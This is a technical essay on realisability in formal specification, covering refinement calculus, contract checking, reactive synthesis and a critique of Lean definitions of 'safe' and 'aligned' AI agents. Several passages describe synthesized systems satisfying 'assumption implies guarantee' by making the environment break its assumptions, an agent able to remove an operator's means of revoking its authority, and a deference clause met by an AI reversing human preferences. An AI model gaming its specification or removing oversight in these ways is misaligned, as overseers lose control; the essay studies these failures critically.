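Computer scientists had met impossible specifications of this kind in the 1980s in the refinement calculus, which turns a specification into a program through small steps that each preserve correctness. In *Programming from Specifications*, Morgan (1994) writes a specification as w : [pre, post], meaning that if the condition pre holds at the start, the program must change only the variables w and finish with post true. One specification refines another if it is at least as good for the customer. The two basic ways to refine a specification are to strengthen the postcondition, so that the customer knows more about the result, and to weaken the precondition, so that the program works in more cases.

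Engineering contracts follow the same rule. *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues, 2022) defines refinement as relaxing a contract's assumptions and strengthening its guarantees.

Morgan starts with a program that must find a square root of x, for x in a limited range. Requiring the non-negative root improves the specification, and accepting every non-negative x improves it further. Dropping the condition on x altogether also counts as an improvement under the laws, but the specification then requires a real square root of −1. The extreme case is w : [true, false], which Morgan calls "magic". It must start from any state and finish in a state where "false" is true. Magic refines every specification, because false implies every postcondition and every precondition implies true, but no code refines magic.

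Edsger Dijkstra, whose theory of programs underlies the refinement calculus, ruled out miracles, which are specifications that no program can meet, with his "Law of the Excluded Miracle". In *On the Refinement Calculus*, Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988) allow miracles because they simplify derivations, much as negative numbers simplify arithmetic even though nobody can take three apples from two. The paper also shows how a miracle can arise by accident. Suppose a programmer has to set x to 0 while changing only x, and decides that the last instruction will copy y into x. The calculus correctly derives that y must be 0 before that instruction runs. The remaining task is then to make y equal 0 without changing y, which no program can do, even though each step of the derivation is valid.

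Morgan calls a specification feasible if, for every initial state that satisfies pre, there is a final value of w that satisfies post. The same "for every … there is" pattern defines strong satisfiability, and for a program that reads all its input before it answers, unknown future inputs add no further difficulty. A specification that asks for a whole number equal to half of 3 fails this test. Some of the literature on contracts uses a much weaker notion. Mallozzi and colleagues call a contract "consistent" if its set of guaranteed behaviours is not empty after they add every behaviour that violates the assumption. Even a contract that guarantees "false" is then consistent, as long as its assumption excludes something. They treat realisability as a separate check.

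Morgan does not test feasibility at each step of a derivation, because a programmer who starts from an infeasible specification can never finish and so cannot deliver a faulty program. Such mistakes take "time, but not human life". This reasoning holds when development must end in code that refines the specification. But a team can complete a compositional proof, present it to a regulator and rely on it before any code exists. A supplier who then receives an impossible contract may well ship a component that nearly meets it. The system proof does not apply to that component, and tests will reveal this only if they happen to include the inputs for which the contract is impossible.

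### A check for realisability, and what it found

After the exercise, Gacek and colleagues added a realisability check to AGREE. It has to establish that some permitted initial state is viable. Because the states may contain integers and real numbers, the algorithm does not delete bad states round by round but runs two tests for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

- Base check: from some permitted initial state, the system can respond to all valid inputs for n steps.
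- Extension check: after any n permitted steps, starting from any state, the system can respond to every valid input for one step more.

If the base check fails for some n, the contract is unrealisable. If both checks succeed for the same n, it is realisable. The base check shows that the system can last n steps, and the extension check shows that it can then take another. The extension check applies again after each new step, so the system can run forever.

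Sometimes neither happens, and the algorithm searches without end. The endless countdown that must never go below 0 is unrealisable, but it passes every base check. The algorithm can also fail to settle a realisable contract. Suppose a contract's states are integers, and it allows no move from 0 but any move from every other state. A system that stays at 1 for ever meets this contract, but the extension check fails for every n because some permitted path of n steps ends at 0.

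The exact base check also takes too much computation. It alternates "for every input" with "there is a response" n times, which current solvers cannot handle even for small n. The tool therefore tests whether *every* permitted path of n steps from an initial state can continue. This simpler check can produce false alarms, but a "realisable" answer is still reliable. For example, the delivery robot above the canal can stay safely in the Shed if it starts there, but it is also allowed to go down to the Quay, where ice leaves it no legal move, so the check would call its specification unrealisable. An extra rule against entering the Slope would fix this. Gacek and colleagues accept the risk of false alarms because they met none in practice and because a failed check now gives engineers a concrete, readable trace that ends in a dead end.

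They applied the tool to 20 component models:

| Models | Realisable | Unrealisable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Infusion pump | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Microwave, mode control | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Microwave, display | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Each definite answer took less than two seconds. Gacek and colleagues confirmed every "unrealisable" by hand and produced an implementation for every "realisable". The tool stopped without an answer on two display contracts after 1,000 seconds, and one of these belongs to the team with the missing assumption about the keypad. The claim that only one team's requirements could be implemented therefore seems to rest partly on the authors' own analysis.

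NASA designed the flight control system for a simulated transport aircraft. Four computers check one another, and in each of them a component multiplies the commands to the actuators by a gain. The gain must be 0 if an actuator command has failed permanently and 1 if the computer's data link to the others has failed, so no gain satisfies both rules when both failures happen together. The engineers who wrote the requirements missed this conflict, as did those who formalised them. The proof that the average signal to each actuator stays within bounds, however many units fail, relies on these rules. The conflict also arises in the kind of situation the system was built for, since it has four computers so that it can survive combinations of failures.

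Backes and colleagues, together with the domain experts, resolved the conflict by always giving the failed command precedence and setting the gain to 0. Gacek and colleagues describe a closely related conflict in the same component, where the data link itself reports that the component has failed. They propose assuming that a failed link will not send such reports. The order of precedence works in any environment, but someone would have to justify the assumption, because it depends on a broken link behaving in a particular way.

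The infusion pump lets patients control their own pain relief. In two of its nine modes, the flow of the drug must be zero. When the alarm detects a severe hazard, the English requirement is that the flow must not exceed a low rate that keeps the vein open, but the formal version set the flow equal to that rate. If a severe alarm comes in one of the two zero-flow modes, the formal requirements conflict, although a flow of zero would have satisfied the English ones. AGREE's consistency check missed this fault too.

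### How often specifications turn out to be unrealisable

These models are not a random sample, and a classroom exercise with six teams is too small to estimate a rate. In a larger study, *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 advanced undergraduates, working in pairs, through a semester of writing specifications for robots, a vacuum cleaner and the traffic lights at a junction. The students were good programmers with no experience of formal methods. They saved 599 versions of 88 specifications, and 12% of the specifications they saved were unrealisable. Unrealisability came up 242 times in their messages and notes, about a tenth of all discussion.

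The 12% figure probably understates how often the students wrote unrealisable specifications. They had a realisability check from the start, and several teams ran it after every small addition, so they could repair many faults before saving their work. In the microwave class, which had no such check, five of six teams failed. This suggests that the check may help, but the tasks and tools were too different for a proper comparison.

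Repairs could be laborious. One team wanted cars at its junction to eventually drive, and the tool reported that there might always be fog. The students added the assumption that fog repeatedly clears, and learned that there might always be roadworks. When they assumed that roadworks also repeatedly end, the specification was still unrealisable, because fog and roadworks could alternate so that one or the other was always present. Another team gave up trying to understand an environment strategy that had more than 200 states. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a case study by more experienced users, likewise reports that new features often made the specification unrealisable and that finding the cause was sometimes very difficult.

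Expert review does not remove the problem either. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, took 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress, and formalised them as 117 distinct requirements. An expert on the robot and an expert on the formal language checked each one. The researchers then tested the realisability of six categories of requirements separately and found faults in four. In the safety category, the tool found four unrealisable groups of related requirements, ran out of time on two more and crashed on another.

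Most of the faults were omissions, because the requirements did not specify the robot's starting situation. But the check also found real conflicts. One rule requires the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there is ambiguity or risk. Another requires it to use several communication channels before confirming if background noise drowns out speech. When noise and risk occur at the same moment, confirming immediately leaves no time to use those channels first. The results do not cover conflicts between categories, because each category was checked separately. The researchers also left out the probabilities that some requirements contain.

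Most available figures on specifications written by language models measure something other than realisability. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on 26 tasks in TLA+, Lamport's specification language. At best, 26.6% of the results were grammatical and 8.6% passed the model checker. The models included small open ones, so these numbers are a poor guide to the strongest current systems, and a specification can fail a model checker for many reasons besides being unrealisable. *Natural Synthesis* had Gemini 3.1 Pro formalise 57 hardware specifications from plain English. On average, about nine were provably equivalent to the reference version and about nine provably different, while the rest were ungrammatical or too hard to compare. These counts don't measure realisability, because a formula can differ from the reference and still be realisable. *LTLGuard*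 (2026), a tool for small language models, aims for formulas that are faithful to the text and mutually consistent, but consistent formulas can still be unrealisable, as in the microwave display example.

*NL2RCtrl* (2026) runs into this problem. It has a language model formalise the same requirement many times, groups equivalent answers, and can then require a controller that satisfies several of the most common readings at once. This is a sensible precaution, because if the combined specification implies what the user meant, any controller that meets it is correct. But each added reading makes the specification stronger, and when the readings contradict one another, no controller can satisfy them all. The combination then implies the user's intention only vacuously, just as magic refines every specification. Because the method has to produce an actual controller or abstain, the user gets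 no answer in this case rather than a false assurance.

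## Assumptions about the environment

Few useful specifications are realisable against an environment that may do anything at all. Engineers therefore usually make a conditional claim: if the environment behaves in a certain way, the system guarantees something in return. With α for the assumption and γ for the guarantee, the claim is realisable if

∃f ∀x (α(x, f(x)) → γ(x, f(x)))

The strategy f must guarantee γ only on traces that satisfy α, and may do anything on other traces. The formula α refers to both the inputs x and the outputs f(x), because the environment's behaviour often depends on what the system does.

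Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard example, a controller for a pump that drains a mine. It has two guarantees:

- If the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because a running pump could ignite the gas.

If high water and methane occur together, the pump would have to be both on and off one step later. The specification is therefore unrealisable, although many traces satisfy it, such as one in which the mine stays dry and free of methane. Assuming that high water and methane never occur at the same step makes the specification realisable. A controller that runs the pump exactly when the water was high one step earlier then meets both guarantees, because methane is never present when the water is high.

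Liveness requirements often need further assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues also require that high water always eventually clears, but the environment could keep methane in the mine forever, and then the pump would never run. They therefore assume that the mine is free of methane for two successive steps infinitely often. One step would not be enough, because in their model the water is sure to fall only after the pump has run for two steps in a row. A realisability check can show that such an assumption is missing, but not whether the mine actually has methane-free periods.

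### Assumptions that no environment meets

If the assumptions contradict one another, "α implies γ" is true of every trace and every system realises it, including one that does nothing. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, a paper on machine-checked proofs about hierarchies of AI agents, therefore requires the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ to have a model M, an interpretation in which they are all true:

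∃M : M ⊨ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ

The contradiction can be indirect. In Gopinath's example, one premise is that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority, while an interface rule allows the agent to remove every means of revocation. Each sounds reasonable in its own document. Whether they conflict depends on timing and on exactly what the interface means, so someone has to formalise both before a solver can find any conflict.

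Consistency is as weak a test for assumptions as it is for guarantees. Suppose an engineer assumes that each input will equal the system's next output. Some traces satisfy this, but a system that reads the input and outputs the opposite violates the assumption immediately, so no environment can guarantee it. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, describe a stronger test called "assumption compatibility", which swaps the two players and checks whether the environment has a strategy that satisfies the assumptions whatever the system does. They consider this rather strict, because an environment may meet some assumptions only when the system behaves reasonably, and the test rejects such assumptions.

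### Assumptions that are consistent but false

Gopinath distinguishes the claim that assumptions can hold together from the claim that they do hold in the deployed system. Finding a model M supports only the first claim, because M is a mathematical object and not an observation of the system. A proof that the assumptions α imply the guarantee γ stays valid if the world changes and α becomes false, but it no longer applies. A proven guarantee can therefore fail in operation without any error in the proof.

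Georgescu and colleagues tested what happens to the pump when high water and methane do coincide. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and added a shield to override forbidden actions. With a fixed shield that enforced both guarantees, the learner succeeded in every run during training, when the assumption held, and in none after the assumption failed. The success rate of a conventional controller synthesised from the same specification also dropped from 100% to 0%, and that of two learners trained under safety constraints but without a shield dropped from 100% to 1%. Only systems with a repaired specification succeeded in the changed mine.

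The same happened in the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must never run out of oxygen. The original specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell twice as fast below a certain level. Shields computed from the wrong rate had worked in training but failed in at least 99% of test episodes. Their winning regions contained states from which the submarine could no longer reach the surface in time.

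When an assumption is false, the system also no longer has to meet its guarantees. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive simultaneously. If more arrive, a system that stops serving all of them still satisfies "α implies γ". Serving most planes, or all of them a little late, would obviously be better, but the formula does not distinguish these outcomes from serving none. Several synthesis methods try to correct this. One, k-resilient synthesis, requires the system to maintain its guarantees through up to k violations of the safety assumptions, and the count resets whenever the environment behaves well for long enough for the system to recover.

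Monitoring assumptions helps only where someone can observe them. Gopinath proposes that a monitor report each assumption as established, violated or unknown, with missing or outdated evidence counting as unknown. Even a correct reading is evidence only about the moment it was taken, so if gas can fill the mine within a second, checking the methane sensor every minute cannot prevent an explosion. The emergency response must also not depend on the assumption that has failed. For example, a system that has lost contact with its operator cannot respond by asking the operator what to do.

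### Systems that make their own assumptions false

A system can also satisfy "α implies γ" by preventing the environment from meeting α. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, then injures one shortly before the end of a match the team is losing.

Their formal example has a client that sends requests r and a system that gives grants g:

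(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The client is assumed to send infinitely many requests but never to repeat one before it gets a grant. If so, the system must grant every request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies this formula, because after its first request the client must either stop asking or ask again too early, and both break an assumption.

GR(1) synthesis rules out this trick because it requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. But if the system has no deadline and must only grant each request *eventually*, refusing all grants works again. The system has not broken its guarantee at any finite moment, and the client still cannot keep both assumptions.

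Ordinary tools produce such strategies. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of six cells. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The assumption is that the obstacle, which is really another robot, keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners, so it can't block the middle of the maze forever. The two could easily take turns. But in the strategy produced by the synthesis tool slugs, the robot waited until the obstacle had moved up, then drove into the lower left corner and stayed there. The obstacle could never return to that corner, so the assumption was false and the robot had no further obligations, even though it never reached the upper left corner.

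Majumdar and colleagues exclude this behaviour with a condition called non-conflictingness, which requires that after every finite stretch of play, the environment still has a way to continue that meets its liveness assumptions. A robot that parks in the obstacle's corner violates the condition as soon as it commits to staying there. The condition cannot be added as another LTL requirement, because LTL formulas are evaluated on each trace separately. Two systems can produce the same trace even if only one of them left the environment an alternative, so the condition must apply to the whole set of traces.

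Their algorithm therefore adds a fourth fixed point to the three nested ones of ordinary GR(1) synthesis, but the time still grows only with the square of the number of states. In the maze, it finds the strategy in which the two take turns. If the environment satisfies its assumptions whenever the system lets it, both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. However, the system only has to leave the environment a way to satisfy its assumptions, and the environment may fail to take it.

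*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) instead ranks strategies by how much cooperation they need from the environment. The best strategies enforce both the assumptions and the guarantees. If no such strategy exists, the method moves down the ranking. At the lower levels, the system cannot force success but keeps working towards it in case the environment helps.

### What an agent system must assume about its tools

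The requirement that the financial planner answer every user request comes from Allegrini and colleagues' list of 30 temporal properties for AI agent systems. Sixteen of the properties are for a "host agent", which splits a request into sub-tasks and delegates them to other agents and software tools. The other 14 are for the life of a single sub-task.

| Kind of property | Host agent | Sub-task | Example |
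|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 6 | 6 | Every sub-task that the host starts eventually produces a result |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | A sub-task starts only after those it depends on have completed |
| Completeness | 1 | – | Every request leads to a plan or a clarification |
| Fairness | 2 | – | Calls to outside agents eventually get a response |
| Reachability | 2 | – | The host can reach a state in which it replies |
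| Transition constraints | – | 3 | A failed sub-task with no fallback gets another try, ends in error or is cancelled |

The requirement to answer is AG(Req → AF Resp), where A means "on every possible run", so it must hold whatever the tools do. The two fairness properties are meant to help, but they restrict the environment, and a host cannot make somebody else's agent reply. Allegrini and colleagues write that these properties verify availability "under adversarial conditions", yet an attacker who controls an outside agent can leave a call unanswered. A timeout, which their definition of fairness permits, solves this. If the host itself records a failure after a minute of silence, it no longer needs to assume that the other side responds.

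A service that returns errors is harder to deal with than one that does not respond. Suppose the plan is to calculate an investment's risk and then invest, but the only available risk service answers every call with an error message.

1. The host may retry, but every sub-task must eventually be completed, cancelled or in error, so it cannot retry forever.
2. The calculation therefore ends in error or cancelled, and both states are permanent.
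3. The investment may start only after the calculation has completed, so it never starts. This already breaks the rule that the host eventually starts every sub-task in a plan.
4. The host may respond to the user only after it has started every sub-task, so the user never gets a response.

The risk service has satisfied the fairness assumption throughout, because an error message counts as a response. To guarantee an answer, the designer needs the much stronger assumption that every sub-task on which another depends eventually *succeeds*, through some retry or fallback. No one can promise this for services run by third parties. A wiser choice would be to change the rules so that the host may skip sub-tasks that can no longer start and report the failure. A reply such as "I could not calculate the risk" would satisfy the requirement to answer, because that requirement does not specify what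 the answer contains.

The 30 properties are realisable without any assumption about tools, because none of them forbids an empty plan. A host that plans nothing, makes no calls and returns a blank reply to every request satisfies them all. The conflict arises for hosts that plan dependent steps, as a useful host would.

Allegrini and colleagues report no check of consistency or realisability, no implementation and no run of a model checker. In a case study, they argue in prose that the properties would constrain attacks such as prompt injection, where outside text overrides an agent's instructions. The case study also relies on a correct "validation module" that decides which outside agents and tools the host may use. They leave deriving models from real code and checking them for violations to future work. That would be useful, but finding that one host violates the properties would not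 show whether another could satisfy them.

### Limited observation and several components

So far, the strategy could read every input. Real components can read only some of them, so their strategies must give the same output whenever the inputs they have read are the same.

In the mine pump example, assuming that high water and methane never coincide, the controller needs only one of its two sensors. With only the water sensor, it runs the pump after detecting high water. With only the methane sensor, it runs the pump after any reading of no methane, which covers every case of high water. With neither sensor, the specification is unrealisable because the controller cannot distinguish high water from methane, and the two require opposite outputs.

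If we drop the assumption and require the pump to run only after high water *without* methane, the methane sensor alone still suffices. The water sensor alone does not, because the required output after high water now depends on whether methane is present. A false assumption may therefore hide the fact that a system lacks a sensor it needs.

Realisability for LTL remains decidable for a single component with partial observation, but may be undecidable for several components. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) studied the problem of finding one finite-state program per processor so that the programs together meet a specification for all inputs. They proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether such programs exist, even for two processors with separate inputs and no communication between them.

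The proof uses the halting problem, as *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) explains when extending the result. It makes the two processors describe the run of a given computer program. Each starts when the environment signals to it and then outputs the program's successive states. If the processors start together, the specification requires their outputs to agree, and if one starts a step later, its states must come just before the other's. Since neither processor can detect when the other started, a false description by either could violate the specification. If the specification also demands that the program eventually halts, the processors can meet it exactly when the program does halt. An algorithm for realisability would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can. The argument fails for a single controller that receives both signals, because it could adjust its two descriptions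 to each other.

Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe later showed that, for components that run in step with one another, realisability is decidable exactly when their arrangement contains no "information fork". *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes a fork as two components that each receive information from the environment that is hidden from the other. Realisability is decidable, for example, when the components can be ranked so that each has all the information available to those below it, which *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) calls hierarchical information. If the components run asynchronously, as agents that call each other over a network do, the problem is already undecidable with two components to design.

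Even when realisability is undecidable, a team of agents may be able to meet its specification, and it may be possible to find out whether it can in a given case. Bounded synthesis tries ever larger implementations, so it will eventually find a finite-state solution if there is one, but it may search forever if there is none. A financial planner in which one agent alone sees the market and another alone sees the bank account contains an information fork. Its designers may therefore be able to build the agents and so prove that their specification is realisable, but they have no general method for proving that it isn't.

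### Repairing an unrealisable specification

When a check returns "unrealisable", the engineer can strengthen the assumptions, weaken the guarantees or ask for a system that satisfies as much of the specification as possible.

Strengthening the assumptions is attractive because it leaves the list of guarantees intact, but the guarantees then cover fewer environments. Any specification becomes realisable under a strong enough assumption, and the strongest is a contradiction, which no environment satisfies. Assuming methane-free periods is defensible if measurements from the mine support it. Without them, the engineer has made the specification realisable only by relying on an untested assumption about the mine.

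Georgescu and colleagues automate the opposite repair. When their monitor detects a violated assumption, the program pauses the learner, weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened, and checks realisability. If the specification is still realisable, the program computes a new shield. Otherwise, it obtains an environment strategy that defeats the system and uses it to weaken the guarantees as well. For the mine pump, the repaired rule is that the pump runs after high water only if there is no methane. The learner with this adaptive shield succeeded in every test, and its rewards were close to those of the learner whose fixed shield had failed.

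"Succeeded" here means that it kept the repaired guarantees, since no controller could have kept the original ones. The repair risks flooding to avoid an explosion. A repair that kept the pump running despite methane whenever the water is high would have been just as realisable. Logic is not enough to choose between the two, so someone who understands mines should review the choice. The repaired rules are at least short enough to read.

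Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2020), in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead let the engineer divide the requirements in advance into hard ones, which the system must meet, and soft ones, which it should meet as far as possible. They grade a soft requirement of the form "always p" by the best level that the system can guarantee:

| Level | Formula | Score |
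|---|---|---|
| p always holds | G p | (1, 1, 1) |
| p holds from some point on | FG p | (1, 1, 0) |
| p holds again and again | GF p | (1, 0, 0) |
| None of these | – | (0, 0, 0) |

In one of their examples, a restaurant robot must serve the VIP area again and again and should never enter the staff office, but the key to the VIP area is in the office. An ordinary synthesis tool would report "unrealisable" and stop. Their method ranks a robot that enters the office once to fetch the key above one that keeps going back.

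With several soft requirements, the method adds up their scores and compares the totals from left to right. Suppose two tables each want service one step after every request, and the robot cannot be at both. Meeting each table's requirement again and again scores (2, 0, 0), which ranks above the (1, 1, 1) for always serving table 1 and neglecting table 2. Comparing the totals from right to left reverses this preference. Dimitrova and colleagues say that the right order depends on the application. Each level is an LTL formula, so the engineer can see what the finished system guarantees.

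The grading suits requirements whose violation does limited damage. "From some point on, the robot stays out of the office" is nearly as good as "the robot never enters the office", but "from some point on, the mine does not explode" is worth very little. Requirements like the one about the mine have to be hard, and if the hard requirements alone are unrealisable, the method cannot produce a system.

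## Arguments that a system is safe by definition

A synthesis tool cannot produce a system when the hard requirements are unrealisable, but an author can still argue for such a system in writing. The author can include safety in the definition of a kind of system, prove that every system of that kind is safe, and recommend building one, without checking whether any system fits the definition.

Take the assistant that must answer every request and never give a harmful answer, and call any assistant that does both "sound". The argument then has three lines:

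1. By definition, a sound assistant answers every request and never gives a harmful answer.
2. So every sound assistant is harmless.
3. So we can have a harmless assistant that answers every request.

Let D(x) mean "x is sound", A(x) mean "x answers every request" and H(x) mean "x never gives a harmful answer". The definition makes D(x) equivalent to A(x) ∧ H(x). Since A(x) ∧ H(x) implies H(x) for any x, line 2, ∀x (D(x) → H(x)), follows, even if the two requirements contradict each other.

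Line 3 does not follow. It needs the premise ∃x D(x), that a sound assistant exists, which is false because no strategy meets both requirements. A company that wants to call its own assistant c harmless on these grounds also needs the premise D(c), that c is sound. To show ∃x D(x), someone has to produce a witness, which is a particular object and a proof that it meets the definition. To show D(c), someone has to verify the finished product. A theoretical witness helps with that only if the product is a faithful copy of it.

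Few people would state the argument this plainly. In practice the definition may be several pages long, so line 2 takes effort to prove and the result looks like a discovery about safe systems.

### Leibniz and the fastest wheel

In the fifth of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes argued that God by definition has every perfection, that existence is a perfection, and that God therefore exists. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied in a 1684 essay, *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas*, that this argument is incomplete because it proves only that God exists if such a being is possible. We can safely draw conclusions about a thing from its definition only once we know that the thing is possible, because a definition with a hidden contradiction supports opposite conclusions.

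His example is the fastest possible motion. Most people would say they understand the phrase, and they could happily reason about a wheel that turns with the fastest motion. But if we lengthen one of its spokes beyond the rim, the tip of the spoke moves faster than a nail in the rim, so the wheel did not have the fastest motion after all. (Relativity does set a top speed, but it also rules out the rigid wheel.)

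Leibniz called a definition "nominal" if it only lists the features by which we recognise a thing, and "real" if it also shows that the thing is possible. We can show this by analysing the concept into parts we know to be compatible, by finding an actual example, or by describing how to produce the thing. Leibniz thought this last kind of definition especially useful, and an engineer would agree, since a working controller shows that its specification can be met.

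The test establishes different properties depending on what we define. The definition "a trace that meets φ" is free of contradiction exactly when φ is satisfiable, and "a strategy that meets φ for every input sequence" exactly when φ is realisable. Some run meets the specification of the display in the students' microwave oven, but the specification is not realisable, because no component can meet it for every input sequence. Leibniz asked Descartes to show that God is possible, since a being whose definition includes existence would exist if it were possible. The engineering argument needs more, because a safe AI system may be possible and never get built.

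### What proof assistants check

Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof, differ in how they treat empty definitions. Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light use higher-order logic. In these systems, a user defines a new type, such as "safe policies", by selecting part of an existing type, and must prove that this part is not empty before the program accepts the new type. The rule is necessary because the logic has an operator that picks an element from any type. With this operator, one can prove that every type has an element, so an empty type would make the logic contradictory.

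Lean has no such rule. It treats propositions as types and proofs as their elements, so it must allow empty types to represent false propositions. A Lean "structure" is a record with named fields, some for data and some for proofs. Lean checks that the fields are well-formed, but not that anyone can fill them. A user can define a structure with one field for a whole number n and another for a proof that n < n, and then prove anything about its instances. To show that a structure has an instance, the user must construct one or separately prove that one exists.

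The rule in higher-order logic gives users limited protection because it covers only types. Users can still define a property, such as "is a safe policy", without proving that anything has it. "Every safe policy is safe" is then as easy to prove in Isabelle as in Lean, and just as uninformative if there are no safe policies.

### A guarantee that the builder has to supply

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses Lean to formalise a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem is about an agent's preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. If the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and if mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion never changes their order (the independence axiom), then the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The paper then uses this theory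 to define several structures for AI safety.

One of them, `SafeExplorationPolicy`, is meant for reinforcement learning. It has six fields:

| Field | What the builder supplies |
|---|---|
| `baseUtility` | A number for how well each action serves the task in each state |
| `safetyValue` | A number v(s, a) for how safe action a is in state s |
| `safetyThreshold` | The lowest acceptable safety value, θ |
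| `policy` | A lottery over actions for each state |
| `safety_guarantee` | A proof that the policy gives positive probability only to actions with v(s, a) ≥ θ |
| `vnm_compliant` | A proof that expected base utility ranks lotteries completely and transitively |

Li presents the guarantee as a theorem that provides "an inviolable barrier against catastrophic actions". In the printed code, the guarantee is a field of `SafeExplorationPolicy`, so anyone who builds an instance must supply the proof. The statement that every `SafeExplorationPolicy` is safe then has a one-line proof, which returns that field.

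Suppose there is one state and one action, the action's safety value is 0, and the threshold is 1. A lottery over a single action must give it probability 1, so the guarantee requires 0 ≥ 1, and no policy meets the definition. One can still prove in Lean that every policy that meets the definition with these values is safe, but one can also prove that every such policy is unsafe.

Sometimes no system satisfies the definition, even though a safe system exists. The delivery robot is safe if it stays in the Shed. But suppose each state consists of a place and the weather, and v is 1 for possible moves that keep the robot dry and 0 for all others. On the icy Quay, the only possible move leads into the canal, so with a threshold of 1 no policy satisfies the guarantee in that state. The guarantee covers all states, including those the robot would never reach, so even a robot that stays in the Shed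 does not satisfy the definition.

The structure can also allow unsafe policies, because the safety values and the threshold are fields that the builder can choose. If the builder gives every action the value 0 and sets the threshold to 0, every policy qualifies, including one that drives into the canal. The last field rules out nothing either, because expected utilities are real numbers and "greater than or equal to" is always complete and transitive on real numbers. The paper's heading for this part also mentions bounded regret, a limit on how much reward the learner loses by exploring, but the code under it does not define regret.

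### An aligned agent with its preferences reversed

Another structure, `AlignedAIPreferences`, defines aligned preferences for an AI system. The AI must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the builder supplies a relation that represents human preferences. Two further clauses are meant to make the AI safe and deferential.

According to Li, the catastrophe clause ensures that the AI will "avoid choices that risk catastrophic outcomes". The code requires that for every lottery p with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery q that the AI ranks at least as high as p. But q can be p itself, and every complete preference relation ranks p at least as high as p. Every agent therefore meets the clause, including one that likes catastrophes best.

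The obvious repair is to require a q that the AI *strictly* prefers to p. This rules out exactly the agents for which some catastrophe is a best outcome. For such an agent, no lottery is better than getting that catastrophe for certain. Any other agent prefers getting its best outcome for certain to any lottery that risks a catastrophe. The repaired clause is still weak. An AI that assigns utility 1 to a cure, 0.9 to a catastrophe and 0 to leaving things as they are would satisfy it, but would choose the catastrophe whenever the cure was unavailable.

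The deference clause has a different problem. The code and the explanation in the paper's appendix do not match:

| Version | Condition, for every lottery r | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | If people prefer q to r, they also prefer p to r | The AI ranks p at least as high as q |
| Code | If people prefer p to r, they also prefer q to r | The AI ranks p at least as high as q |

In the explanation, the AI must rank p at least as high as q whenever people do, but the code requires that ranking whenever people rank q at least as high as p. Suppose people rank lotteries by the expected value of a utility function h. An AI with the utility function −h, which reverses every human preference, then meets the printed clause. An AI with the utility function h does not, unless people are indifferent between all outcomes. An AI that is indifferent between all outcomes meets it whatever people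 want. Lean cannot detect the mistake because both versions are well-formed.

The indifferent AI is also the only one that fits the whole printed definition, because of a slip in the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent ranks p at least as high as q and q at least as high as r, and strictly prefers p to r. The printed axiom requires the agent to strictly prefer some mixture of p and r, with positive weight on each, to q. But if q is p itself, the agent must strictly prefer a mixture of p and the worse option r to p, which the independence axiom rules out. So an agent that fits the definition cannot have any strict preferences. The usual axiom avoids this by applying only when q lies strictly between p and r. With that axiom, the AI that reverses every human preference fits the whole definition.

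With the axiom and both clauses repaired, the definition rules out bad agents, but it may now rule out all of them. Real people often violate the independence axiom, and the structure deliberately allows for human preferences that break the rules of rationality. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, in which people choose between these lotteries:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
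- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people prefer A to B but prefer D to C. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the AI's utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Its expected utility for A minus that for B is 0.11u₁ − 0.10u₅ − 0.01u₀, and its expected utility for C minus that for D is the same. If people's preferences are complete and transitive, the repaired deference clause requires the AI to rank A at least as high as B and D at least as high as C. Both differences must therefore be 0, so the AI is indifferent between A and B.

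If lottery A is changed to include a small enough chance of paying nothing, people who clearly prefer A to B will still prefer the changed version to B. The AI must then rank the changed version at least as high as B, and therefore at least as high as A, which is possible only if u₀ ≥ u₁. But people also prefer $1 million to nothing, so u₁ ≥ u₀. The two utilities must be equal, and then u₅ must equal them as well. The only AI that defers to these people is one that assigns all three outcomes the same utility. If getting nothing counts as a catastrophe, the repaired catastrophe clause forbids it from tying for the best outcome, so no agent fits the definition.

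Each repaired clause looks sensible by itself, and nobody would notice the conflict by reading the code. Other definitions of deference, such as Aran Nayebi's deference utility for corrigible agents, need a witness for the same reason.

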